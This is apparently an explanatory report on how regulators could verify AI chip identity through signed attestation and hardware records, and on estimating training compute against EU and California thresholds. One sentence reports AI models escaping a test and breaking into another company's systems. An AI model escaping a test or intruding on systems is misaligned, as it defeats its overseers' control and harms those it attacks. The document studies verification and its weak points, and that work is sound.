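The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the approach with laptops and servers from several manufacturers. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Dell's tool checked a server against a signed list of its parts. The tool checked the signature on the certificate, followed the chain to Dell's root, and challenged the server's management controller to prove that it held the private key. If any of these checks failed, the tool stopped. Otherwise it compared the server's current parts with the list and reported anything missing or different.

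On a computer that used Intel's verification tools, the team also substituted another system's component data and, in a separate test, supplied an incorrect platform certificate. Both checks failed, as they should have. The team also changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer to imitate a swapped part, and the monitoring software detected the change.

These results show that the tools worked as designed in fairly simple cases. They provide little evidence of how the tools would perform against a determined opponent, since Diamond and colleagues state that the evaluation was neither comprehensive nor a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers. Some of the software was a prototype that its developers did not intend for everyday use.

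A check against a platform certificate is also only as reliable as the information compared with it. Intel's tool, for example, scanned the memory modules, but a module's serial number normally comes from its unsigned SPD record, so a different module with a copied record could match the certificate.

Three Seagate hard drives in the demonstration could provide better evidence because each had its own keys and could sign its answer to a challenge. The identity check used a timestamp as the challenge, which is new each time but predictable. The firmware check used 16 random bytes, which is closer to what SPDM requires. An AI server whose accelerators signed answers to challenges with their own keys would give a verifier much better evidence than a signed list of their serial numbers.

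### Repairs

When a technician replaces a part, the computer no longer matches its platform certificate. The Trusted Computing Group addresses this with a delta certificate, another signed statement that lists the changes. Anyone can issue one, and the verifier decides whether to trust the issuer.

Diamond and colleagues write that the computer's owner generally issues the delta certificate. That is fine for a company tracking its own laptops, but a regulator that accepted delta certificates from a developer would be relying on the developer's word for the changes it wanted to check.

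After a server repair, Dell's own technicians create a new list, and Dell signs it. The same arrangement for accelerators would keep the developer from certifying its own changes, but the manufacturer would have to take part in every repair. That could be a serious burden in a cluster of 10,000 chips, where failures are routine.

### Installing and losing keys

A manufacturer has to give every chip a key without letting anyone else obtain it. Ideally the chip generates the key itself and reveals only the public half. The controller in the Dell server creates its own keys and signs a request for a certificate, which Dell's factory grants. If the factory writes the secret into the chip instead, it could keep a copy. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that the manufacturer or the owner may know a DICE device secret, depending on how it was installed. Anyone with a copy could answer challenges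 in the chip's place, which would be especially troubling if the copy belonged to an owner under inspection.

Signed identities are hard to add to chips that left the factory without keys, because the manufacturer would need some other way to confirm which chip it had before certifying a new key.

A chip can also lose its key through a fault. It would still be a genuine H100 and could still train models, but it couldn't prove its identity. A verifier would probably have to tolerate a few such failures. If it tolerated them in 1 percent of chips, 100 of the developer's 10,000 chips could go unidentified, and some of those might never have had a valid key.

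An update to DICE itself can cause similar trouble by changing a device's identifier. The Trusted Computing Group strongly recommends certifying the new identity when this happens.

### Trusting the manufacturer

All of these checks depend on the manufacturer's root key. Anyone who controls it, including a thief, can certify a chip that doesn't exist or list the wrong type for a real one, and the signatures will still pass every test. To catch this, the verifier could look for discrepancies in sales records or inspect some of the chips.

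Customers are better protected when the chip's maker and the cloud operator are different companies, because the two would have to collude to deceive a customer. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. Google, for instance, designs the TPUs it runs in its data centers, so a regulator checking one of those data centers would be accepting certificates from the company under inspection.

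SPDM lets a device hold several certificate chains, and BlueField-3 has space for customers' own. A customer could install its own certificate on delivery and use it to recognize the same device later, without checking against Nvidia's root certificate again. The customer would still rely on Nvidia's hardware to protect the private key.

### When a key leaks

If someone obtains a chip's private key, the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate. This helps only if somebody discovers the leak and the verifier has an up-to-date revocation list, which may be hard to get in a data center cut off from the internet. A leak is worse if the key is an intermediate one that signed certificates for a whole batch of chips. Revoking that key's certificate would disqualify every genuine chip in the batch until the manufacturer certified it again.

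Under ICAO's standard for passports, a revoked certificate or a failed signature doesn't necessarily make the document invalid, and the receiving country may rely on its other security features. A verifier of AI chips could likewise treat a failed check as a reason to inspect the hardware rather than as proof of cheating.

There are also commercial reasons for caution. The Trusted Computing Group notes that AI supercomputers with thousands of TPUs have almost no spare capacity, and that one mistaken result could lead operators to reject hardware worth millions. It argues that scrapping machines over failed checks is defensible only if false alarms are rare. Until they are, operators will be tempted to ignore failures, which would make the checks much less useful.

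Researchers with physical access to the hardware have also extracted attestation keys from some commercial systems. Vendors have generally replied that such attacks fall outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is designed to resist. That position makes some sense for a product meant mainly to stop malicious software and remote intruders. It is much less reassuring to a regulator or a rival state, because the developer under inspection may have had the chips in its building for years.

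Ansari separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries and argues that hardware for AI governance should make tampering evident but doesn't have to make it impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes this approach when it verifies nuclear materials. A signature alone can't reveal tampering, because one made with a stolen key looks exactly like one from the chip. The evidence would have to come from the hardware, for example from a seal or enclosure that shows damage when someone opens it.

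## What do today's AI accelerators already report about themselves?

Many data-center accelerators already carry an identity record that lists the maker, part number and serial number, with at most a checksum to protect it. Recent Nvidia GPUs can also sign a report on their identity and firmware, but this report doesn't include how long the chip has run or what it has computed. Nvidia's management software shows some figures on running time, but they are unsigned.

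### An EEPROM much like SPD's

Intel's N3000 accelerator card carries a record much like the SPD record. According to Intel (2020), a small EEPROM on the card holds the board's manufacturer, model number, serial number, and place and date of manufacture. An early SPD record has optional entries for the same five things. Unlike the GPUs that train large models, the N3000 is built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure.

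The EEPROM runs on auxiliary power from the slot, so the server's management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware, can read it even when the card's main 12-volt supply is off. An operator could take an inventory without starting the accelerators. The card's user guide (Intel, 2019) describes no other way to read the record. Intel's description of the EEPROM doesn't mention a signature.

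The H100 has a similar component. Nvidia's (2022) product brief for the version that plugs into a PCIe expansion slot lists an identity EEPROM at the same bus address as Intel's. Memory modules use addresses from the same range for their SPD records.

Both cards use a format for field replaceable units (FRUs), which are parts that a technician can swap on site. Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell's *Platform Management FRU Information Storage Definition* (2015), which first appeared in 1998, defines the format. It is more flexible than SPD because each text entry in a FRU record starts with a byte that gives its encoding and length, whereas an SPD entry always has the same position and length.

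Xilinx's *FRU Board Info* shows how this works on Alveo accelerator cards, which are now AMD products. The byte before the serial number is CE in hexadecimal, or 11001110 in binary. The first two bits, 11, mean ordinary text with one byte per character. The other six, 001110, equal 14, so the next 14 bytes are the serial number. The part number follows in the same format, preceded by C9 because it has nine characters. This part of the record ends with a one-byte checksum.

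AMD's server GPUs have FRU records too. The Linux kernel documentation's *Misc AMDGPU driver information* explains that AMD's driver can show the manufacturer, product name, part number and serial number from this record, but only for certain server cards. Russell's *drm/amdgpu*, the change that added this feature to the driver, notes that consumer cards don't have the FRU chip. On newer GPUs, the driver also shows a unique ID that stays the same when the card moves to another machine. This ID would help a verifier recognize a card it had seen before, provided the verifier could trust the machine that displayed the ID.

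### Vital product data

PCIe cards can carry another plain record, called vital product data. It begins with the product's name, followed by a read-only list of details. The open-source boot program iPXE has codes for a manufacturer ID, a serial number and a checksum in that list. It also has a code for an asset tag in a separate writable area, where an owner can put its own inventory number. The record is optional, and Nvidia's brief for the H100 card lists the FRU EEPROM but not vital product data.

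Linux presents the record as a file. If the device has a writable area, the matching part of the file is also writable. According to the Linux kernel documentation, some devices may have malformed data.

In April 2025 a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, *PCI VPD checksum ambiguity*, pointed out that the PCIe 6.0 specification gives two incompatible descriptions of the checksum calculation. Both require the bytes to add up to zero (ignoring overflow beyond one byte), but one starts adding at the beginning of the whole record and the other at the beginning of the read-only list, which normally comes after the product name. A later message, *Re: PCI VPD checksum ambiguity*, reported data from only one company, Broadcom, whose devices started at the beginning of the record. It also mentioned a proposal to make the specification match what manufacturers had done. The question would probably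 have been settled earlier if much software had depended on this checksum.

### Nvidia's InfoROM and management tool

Nvidia GPUs also have an InfoROM, a small store of configuration and state data that survives a loss of power. It can hold, for example, a lifetime count of memory errors, which helps an operator decide when to replace a card. Software can test the InfoROM with Nvidia's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo*, which reads it and verifies its checksums, but these catch only accidental damage.

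Operators usually see this information through nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line management tool. Nvidia's manual for the tool describes several identifiers for each GPU: a serial number, which matches the one printed on the board's label; a UUID (universally unique identifier), which doesn't appear on any label; and a 64-bit "per device identifier." The serial number and UUID are not supposed to change. On some systems the tool can also report the GPU's slot, tray and chassis serial number, which would help an inspector find a particular chip in a large hall.

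A verifier that counts chips by serial number could undercount them, because several GPUs on one board may share the board's number. Counting UUIDs avoids this problem.

The tool also reports two kinds of usage data. The first, "Time Run," is a cumulative time that Nvidia describes as tracking the lifetime of the GPU's driver. It probably includes idle time, since the driver can stay loaded when no program is using the GPU. The second comes from an accounting mode that collects statistics on each program, including its execution time. These statistics are the tool's closest equivalent to a job record, but an administrator has to turn the mode on and can clear the statistics at any time. The list of programs also has a fixed size, so new entries eventually overwrite the oldest ones.

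This information is useful and probably accurate for an operator managing its own machines, but it is weak evidence for an outsider because it arrives as text from a computer that the owner controls.

### How an Nvidia GPU proves what it is

Nvidia added a stronger check for customers who don't want to trust their cloud operator. Its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, introduced confidential computing on GPUs. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine that the processor shields from the operator's software, and data is encrypted as it travels between that virtual machine and the GPU. Before sending anything secret, the customer can use Nvidia's attestation, which uses the SPDM protocol, to check that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has changed its firmware.

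The verifier sends the GPU a fresh 32-byte random number through Nvidia's driver. A processor on the GPU includes this number in a report and signs the report. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board.

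To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU: the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The attestation certificate covers the key that signed the report. The GPU derives this key from measurements it makes at startup. The device identity certificate covers a permanent key that Nvidia fuses into each chip during manufacturing. The driver provides the other three certificates, which lead up to Nvidia's root certificate, but the verifier uses its own copy of the root.

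The verifier then sends an Nvidia web service a request, containing another fresh number, to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, which makes the verifier's software issue a warning. Revocation matters because the device certificates practically never expire. In a sample result from Intel (2026), they expire on the last day of the year 9999.

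Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the values that Nvidia expects. It uses the version numbers in the report to download two signed lists, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, and checks the signatures on those as well. If any measurement differs from the permitted values, the GPU fails. (The cause could be harmless, since some memory repairs also alter measurements.)

The name "driver measurements" is misleading. According to an answer in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly." The driver itself runs on the host computer, and one user found that the check still passed after he had modified the driver. Checking the host's software requires the main processor's own attestation. For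 that reason, Intel recommends checking the processor and GPU together, and describes a GPU-only check as an incomplete solution.

Nvidia is involved in every stage of this process. It makes the chip, certifies the key, runs the revocation service, publishes the expected measurements and often checks the evidence too. Intel's attestation service, for example, verifies the evidence from Intel's processors itself but normally forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Intel also offers a local verifier, but it still depends on Nvidia for the expected measurements and the status of the certificates. A regulator could compare the measurements on its own computers, but it would still rely on Nvidia for the expected values.

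### What the claims include and omit

A successful check produces a set of signed statements, called claims, that other software can read. The current version in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* has 31 for each GPU, many of them about whether some intermediate step succeeded. They cover the following matters:

| Matter | What the claims give |
|---|---|
| Freshness | Whether the report contains the verifier's random number |
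| Identity | The hardware model, a unique ID for the GPU and an ID for the firmware's maker |
| Certificates | Expiry dates, validity, and the status and reason for any revocation |
| Firmware | The driver and VBIOS versions, and whether the measurements match Nvidia's |
| Settings | Whether Secure Boot is on and whether debugging is off |
| Connections | Optionally, identifiers for the GPU's links to the switches that join it to other GPUs |

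These claims are good evidence that the response came from a genuine Nvidia GPU, but they identify its type less precisely than a buyer might expect. Intel's sample result gives the hardware model as GB100, which is a chip design, not a product. Nvidia has used the H100's chip design, the GH100, in other products, including the H200, which has more memory, and the H20, a slower product for the Chinese market. The hardware model alone might not distinguish these products, which could greatly affect an estimate of training compute.

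The VBIOS measurements probably let a verifier identify the product more exactly than the model name alone would, because the verifier can check which of Nvidia's lists of expected values the GPU matches. One such list, quoted on a wiki of the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards), has the numbers 1010 and 0200 in its name. The same numbers appear in Nvidia's brief as the product code of the H100 PCIe card.

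The claims also omit the serial number on the board's label. A regulator working from invoices would need a way to match those serial numbers to the unique IDs in the claims, and Nvidia is the obvious party to provide it.

For estimating training compute, the larger omission is how the GPU has been used. None of the 31 claims gives the hours it has run, the operations it has performed or the job it was doing. A new GPU and one that has trained models at full load for three years would produce the same set of claims. The measurements cover the GPU's firmware and configuration but not the customer's program.

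### Which products can do this

As of June 2026, Intel's service supported attestation for two Nvidia products that Intel and its customers had tested, the H100 and the newer Blackwell-generation B200. Intel's software libraries also list the H200 and B100. Other types might work, but Intel hadn't verified them. Its lists don't include Rubin, a later generation that already appears in the manual for Nvidia's management tool. Nvidia's documentation also sometimes lags behind its products. According to that documentation, one claim confirms that the GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation, but two Blackwell GPUs pass it in Intel's sample result.

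Support for several GPUs at once is fairly new. For their experiments, Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could assign only one to a protected virtual machine, because Nvidia's software didn't yet allow more. Intel's service can now attest up to eight GPUs in one request, and it returns an overall pass or fail and a separate set of claims for each GPU. Checking the 10,000 H100s in the example in batches of eight would take 1,250 requests. The requests are easy to automate, but the service doesn't combine the results into a statement about the whole cluster.

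Network equipment also matters because thousands of chips can train one model only if they exchange data quickly. Nvidia offers SPDM attestation on its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, its BlueField-3 network processor and its NVLink6 switch chip, which connects GPUs to one another. These use SPDM 1.1, three versions behind the latest. A verifier could in principle check the accelerators and much of the network between them, at least in a recent cluster built entirely from Nvidia's parts.

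Hardware that can attest does not necessarily do so in practice. One of Intel's libraries works only if the operator has switched on confidential computing, and a single unsupported GPU in the machine causes an error. A developer that trains models in its own building has little reason to protect its data from the operator, because it is the operator, so it may never have turned the feature on.

### What independent researchers could find out

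Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to learn how Nvidia's design works. Nvidia has published few detailed specifications, so they pieced together information from patents, a conference presentation, forum posts and Nvidia's kernel driver, the only part of the system whose source code is public. They also modified the driver to observe its communication with an H100.

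In this design, three small processors on the GPU start in sequence and check signatures on firmware before running it. A large part of the GPU's memory, for example 90 percent, can become a protected region that the host can't read directly. The GPU encrypts data leaving that region for the host, using keys it has established with the customer's virtual machine.

One experiment gives an idea of how much the protected mode hides. The researchers tried to read more than 4 million locations in the address range for the GPU's registers, which are small storage locations that software uses to control the hardware and read its status. They did this on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in protected mode. In normal mode, about 8 percent of the locations returned a nonzero value. In protected mode, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02 percent, and nearly all the others returned zero. Nvidia doesn't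 document these 1,042 locations, so the researchers couldn't determine what all of them were for and asked the company to explain.

Other gaps concern attestation itself. In Nvidia's patents, one of the GPU's processors produces the signed report, while the conference presentation suggests a different one does. It is also unclear how the GPU checks and starts the last of its three processors, and how Nvidia installs and updates that processor's firmware. Gu and colleagues offer informed guesses on several of these points and label them as speculation. They consider it unimportant for users which processor produces the report, since both are inside the part of the chip that users have to trust anyway.

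That is reasonable for a bank renting a GPU, because the bank has already decided to trust Nvidia. A regulator that wanted more could ask Nvidia for confidential documents. A rival government probably couldn't get those documents or wouldn't believe them, so it would have only a report from a system whose workings it can't examine.

Confidential computing also wasn't designed for verifying a training run. It protects an honest customer from a dishonest operator, and the verifying software normally runs inside the customer's own virtual machine. In a dispute about training compute, the customer is often the developer whose statement is in doubt. The GPU's signature can still help, because a regulator can choose the random number and check the signed report itself. But the regulator would need the developer's cooperation to send the number to each GPU and get the report back, and the developer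 would decide which GPUs to include.

### Other makers' chips

Customers usually rent Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips through the makers' own clouds, so they have no server of their own from which to read an EEPROM. Amazon does provide a signed "instance identity document" for each rented machine, which includes the machine's type and region. A trn2.48xlarge machine has 16 Trainium2 chips, so its document implies both the kind and number of chips. The signature comes from Amazon rather than the chips, so the document could satisfy a regulator who distrusts the developer only if the regulator trusts Amazon. Google's remote checks on its own chips likewise help only an outsider who trusts Google.

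Huawei's management tool for its Ascend accelerators, npu-smi, shows a board's manufacturer, model and serial number, much as Nvidia's tool does. A root certificate from Huawei would raise the same doubts abroad as one from Nvidia.

Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity, partly addresses these doubts. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. A manufacturer builds the Caliptra block into its own chip, where the block measures the first firmware and derives keys as DICE does. Because the design is public, outsiders can look for mistakes in it directly, whereas Gu and colleagues could examine Nvidia's design only indirectly. Outsiders would still have to trust that the finished chip matches the published design, and the manufacturer would still install the secrets and sign the certificates.

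### Is there a common standard?

The FRU format comes closest to a cross-vendor equivalent of SPD for plain identity records. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all use FRU records on some of their products. Nvidia's *System EEPROMs* describes FRU records on BlueField processors, which have an extra section for network addresses. DMTF, the association behind SPDM, issued a second standard for such data, the *Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) for FRU Data Specification* (2011).

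Manufacturers have less reason to supply FRU records than SPD records. Computers need the timings in an SPD record, so every module maker has to supply them. The FRU entries on the cards described above only identify the hardware, so an accelerator would train a model equally well with an empty record. AMD leaves the FRU chip out of its consumer cards.

Signed reports are less uniform. SPDM standardizes how to request certificates and measurements, but each maker decides what to measure. For example, eight of Nvidia's 31 claims have general names, such as "hwmodel" for the hardware model and "dbgstat" for the debugging status, and most of these eight names come from an internet standard for attestation. The names of the other 23 begin with "x-nvidia," and another company's software would have to be programmed to interpret them.

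Even within Nvidia, the format of expected measurements varies. In April 2025, the IETF wiki recorded that the company used one format for ConnectX-7 network cards and another for everything else. The ConnectX-7 file named Nvidia as the maker but had no standard entry for the product type, so general-purpose software couldn't sort the values by product. One of its five measurements was also undocumented, and the wiki's contributors guessed its meaning from the BlueField-3 manual.

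None of these standards defines a signed record of an accelerator's type and speed that every maker must provide. A verifier checking a data center with chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei could perhaps collect a serial number from each in a similar form. To check anything else, it would need separate software, root certificates and expected measurements for each company, and would have to work out the speed of each type of chip itself.

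## How is training compute counted, and which figures could a chip record supply?

A verifier who knows a chip's type can look up its top speed. To calculate how much computation a training run used, the verifier also needs to know how many chips ran it, for how long, and how close they came to that speed. A trustworthy identity record would largely establish the top speed and help with the number of chips. The other two figures have to come from elsewhere, and they can be so uncertain that the verifier can't tell whether a run on a given cluster exceeded a legal limit.

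### The legal limits

The main training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, or 10 trillion trillion operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities". The Act classes such a model as one with systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

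The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks after the powers took effect, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

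The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, among other changes, but leaves the limit in Article 51 unchanged. The Commission can change the limit by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the limit among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The limit dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it within months.

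California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, defining frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another AI company's systems.

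Lawmakers have practical reasons for regulating by training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that it tends to rise with a model's abilities, and that it singles out the companies with the most money. Outsiders can also check it, at least in principle. Erben and colleagues warn that the link between compute and ability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer a question, and training compute doesn't include that reasoning.

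In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders asking them to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including claims about compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes the letter.

### From chips to FLOP

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to estimate training compute. The guidelines aren't binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports, and it should document its assumptions. With that margin, a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU limit, could have taken anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25.

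One of the two methods in the annex starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the number of seconds they were in use. H is peak performance, a chip's theoretical maximum FLOP per second. U is utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieved.

The Commission applies this formula to an unnamed language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 use. It takes the H100's peak as 989 TFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second and assumes 50 percent utilization. The chip-hours already combine N and L, since 370 chips running for 1,000 hours come to the same as 1,000 chips running for 370. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so:

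370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations. By either figure, training the model used about a fifteenth of the compute that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk.

If a cluster has several types of chip, H is the average of their peaks, weighted by the number of each type. Suppose that only 6,000 of the 10,000 chips in the example cluster are H100s and the other 4,000 are A100s, whose peak the Commission puts at 300 TFLOP per second. Then:

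H = (6,000 × 989 + 4,000 × 300) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 713 TFLOP per second

In 30 days at 40 percent utilization, this mixed cluster would perform 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP under the same conditions, so a verifier needs an accurate count of each type of chip. The simple average assumes all the chips run for the same time and achieve the same utilization. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

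### Where each figure would come from

The four factors depend on different kinds of evidence:

| Factor | What a trustworthy chip record could supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| H, peak performance | The chip's type, and so its peak for each number format | Which format the run used |
| N, number of chips | A list of distinct, genuine chips | Which of them worked on the run, and whether the list is complete |
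| L, time in use | Nothing | The operator's billing or scheduling records |
| U, utilization | Nothing | The developer's training logs, or measurements of the chips at work |

To settle H, the record would have to name the product, since "GH100" alone could mean an H100 or the slower H20.

Utilization depends on the program as well as the hardware. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and a failure can halt many of them at once. Nvidia's management tool displays a figure called GPU utilization, but this measures only the share of time the chip was running any program at all. A chip could show 100 percent on that measure while running at only 20 percent of its peak, so a verifier who used that figure in the formula would overstate the compute fivefold.

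Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. A chip record would be most useful at that point, because a developer may already know N and H from the chips it has bought or reserved but can only forecast L and U.

### When the chip's type decides the answer

An estimate of training compute can be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong chip type. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 A100s would perform 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. A verifier who took them for H100s would get 1.0 × 10^25, about 3.3 times too much. A regulator would worry more about the opposite error, in which a developer declares A100s but uses H100s. The declared compute would then be less than a third of the limit, while the actual compute would be slightly above it. The Commission's 30 percent margin is far too small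 to cover this gap. Signed records tied to keys inside the chips would be most valuable for confirming the chip type.

A few misidentified chips barely change the compute estimate. If some of the chips listed as H100s were really A100s, they would have to make up about 43 percent of the cluster before the estimate was off by 30 percent. A verifier who only wants to estimate compute can therefore tolerate 100 out of 10,000 chips failing an identity check. Omitted chips matter more. If the cluster had 5,000 H100s beyond the 10,000 listed, the real total would be 50 percent above the declared one.

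Knowing H and N also gives an upper bound on training compute, provided the verifier is sure of L. No chip can exceed its peak, so the verifier can set U to 100 percent. For 10,000 A100s over 30 days, this bound is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If no other chips took part, the run must have stayed below the EU limit.

### When it doesn't

The same calculation for 10,000 H100s gives 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too high to rule anything out under EU law. Suppose that the verifier has confirmed the identity of every chip and knows that all of them worked on the run for the full 30 days. The estimate still depends on utilization:

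| Utilization | Training compute in 30 days (FLOP) | Compared with the EU limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 × 10^24 | About half |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 | Below |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10^25 | Just above |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10^25 | Above |

The run crosses the limit at 39 percent. A developer whose chips achieved 40 percent could claim 30 percent and bring its estimate under the limit, and the identity records would contain nothing to disprove the claim.

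At 40 percent utilization, the cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP after a little over 29 days, so a dispute about the last day of the run could also decide which rules apply. The same cluster would take about 293 days to reach California's limit.

### From the model to FLOP

The other method in the Commission's annex doesn't involve chips. For many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model processes the text, each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or four.

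The Commission's first example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters that was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

D counts every pass through the data. In another of the Commission's examples, the developer made 164 passes through a data set of 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion. Someone who knew the size of the data set but not the number of passes would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

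The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion of them for each token, putting the full 600 billion into the formula would overstate the compute 15-fold.

### Checking one estimate against the other

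The two methods should give similar results for the same run. Erben and colleagues list checking that the results agree as one possible way to verify a declared amount of compute.

Suppose the developer in the example says it used its 10,000 H100s for 30 days to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The model-based estimate is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run would have needed 35 percent utilization. That is below the 50 percent the Commission assumes in its examples, but quite believable.

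Now suppose an identity check finds that the chips are A100s. They could have performed at most 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, which is less than the model needed, so some part of the developer's account must be wrong. The developer may have used more chips, trained for longer or processed fewer tokens.

The comparison can also show that the declared run was too small to account for the chips' capacity. If the developer declared only 3 trillion tokens, the H100s would have needed just 7 percent utilization. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as long interruptions or other jobs on the same machines. But the developer may also have trained the model on more data than it declared, so a verifier would have good reason to ask for the logs.

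The Commission's own H100 example looks odd when checked this way. The annex lists 1 billion parameters for the model but doesn't give its number of training tokens. For the two methods to agree on 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the model would have needed about 110 trillion tokens, three times the annex's highest listed figure of 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, utilization would have been about 16 percent instead of the assumed 50. Alternatively, the 370,000 hours may include work that the model-based formula leaves out. The discrepancy makes no legal difference here, since both estimates are far below 10^25, but a similar one could easily matter for a larger model.

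Agreement between the estimates isn't always independent evidence. Developers often calculate utilization from the speed of training, by dividing the operations that the model needs by the operations that the chips could have performed:

U = (6 × P × D) ÷ (N × L × H)

Putting this value of U into the hardware formula cancels N, L and H and leaves C = 6 × P × D. The two methods then agree even if the number of chips is wrong. To learn anything from the comparison, the verifier has to get U from another source, or at least judge whether the implied value is reasonable.

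A developer could also understate its chips and training tokens by the same proportion. Suppose it used 15,000 H100s at 35 percent utilization and 22.4 trillion tokens, but declared 10,000 chips and 15 trillion tokens. The chip-based and token-based estimates would both be 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while the real figure was about 1.35 × 10^25. Anyone can count the parameters of a published model, but can't tell from them how many tokens it was trained on. The verifier would need to examine the training data and logs, or find the other 5,000 chips.

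### One chip, several peaks

The 989 TFLOP per second in the Commission's example is the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, the peak is about twice as high. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their number format.

If the example cluster used 8-bit numbers and still achieved 40 percent of the 8-bit peak, it would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. A verifier who assumed 16-bit numbers would calculate half that amount from the same chips and hours. Comparing the result with the model-based estimate would help reveal the error, because that estimate would imply an improbable 80 percent utilization at the 16-bit peak.

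An identity record could list a peak for each format, much as an SPD record lists several timings. It couldn't show which format a later run would use, and many runs combine several. A cautious verifier could assume the highest peak of any format the run might plausibly have used. For the 10,000 H100s, that would raise the upper bound to about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, still only half of California's limit.

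### Operations that don't count

Chips often perform more operations than the developer has to report. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers commonly discard some and recompute them later. The Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out of the reported total.

Repeating the entire forward pass adds about two operations per parameter and token, raising the total from six to eight. The chips then perform a third more operations than the developer reports. The gap grows if they also run tests of the model, which the Commission excludes as well. A developer could correctly declare 10^25 FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier who measured the chips' activity would find 50 percent more than declared, which is outside the 30 percent margin.

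Engineers therefore distinguish between two kinds of utilization. Hardware utilization includes every operation that the chips perform, while model utilization includes only those that the model needs. With full recomputation, 40 percent hardware utilization corresponds to 30 percent model utilization. For the example cluster, hardware utilization gives 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and model utilization gives 7.7 × 10^24, which are on opposite sides of the EU limit. The Commission's formula specifies only "GPU utilisation," but its exclusion of recomputation implies the lower figure. If a developer reported its recomputation separately, a verifier could reconcile the two figures.

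### Work on other chips

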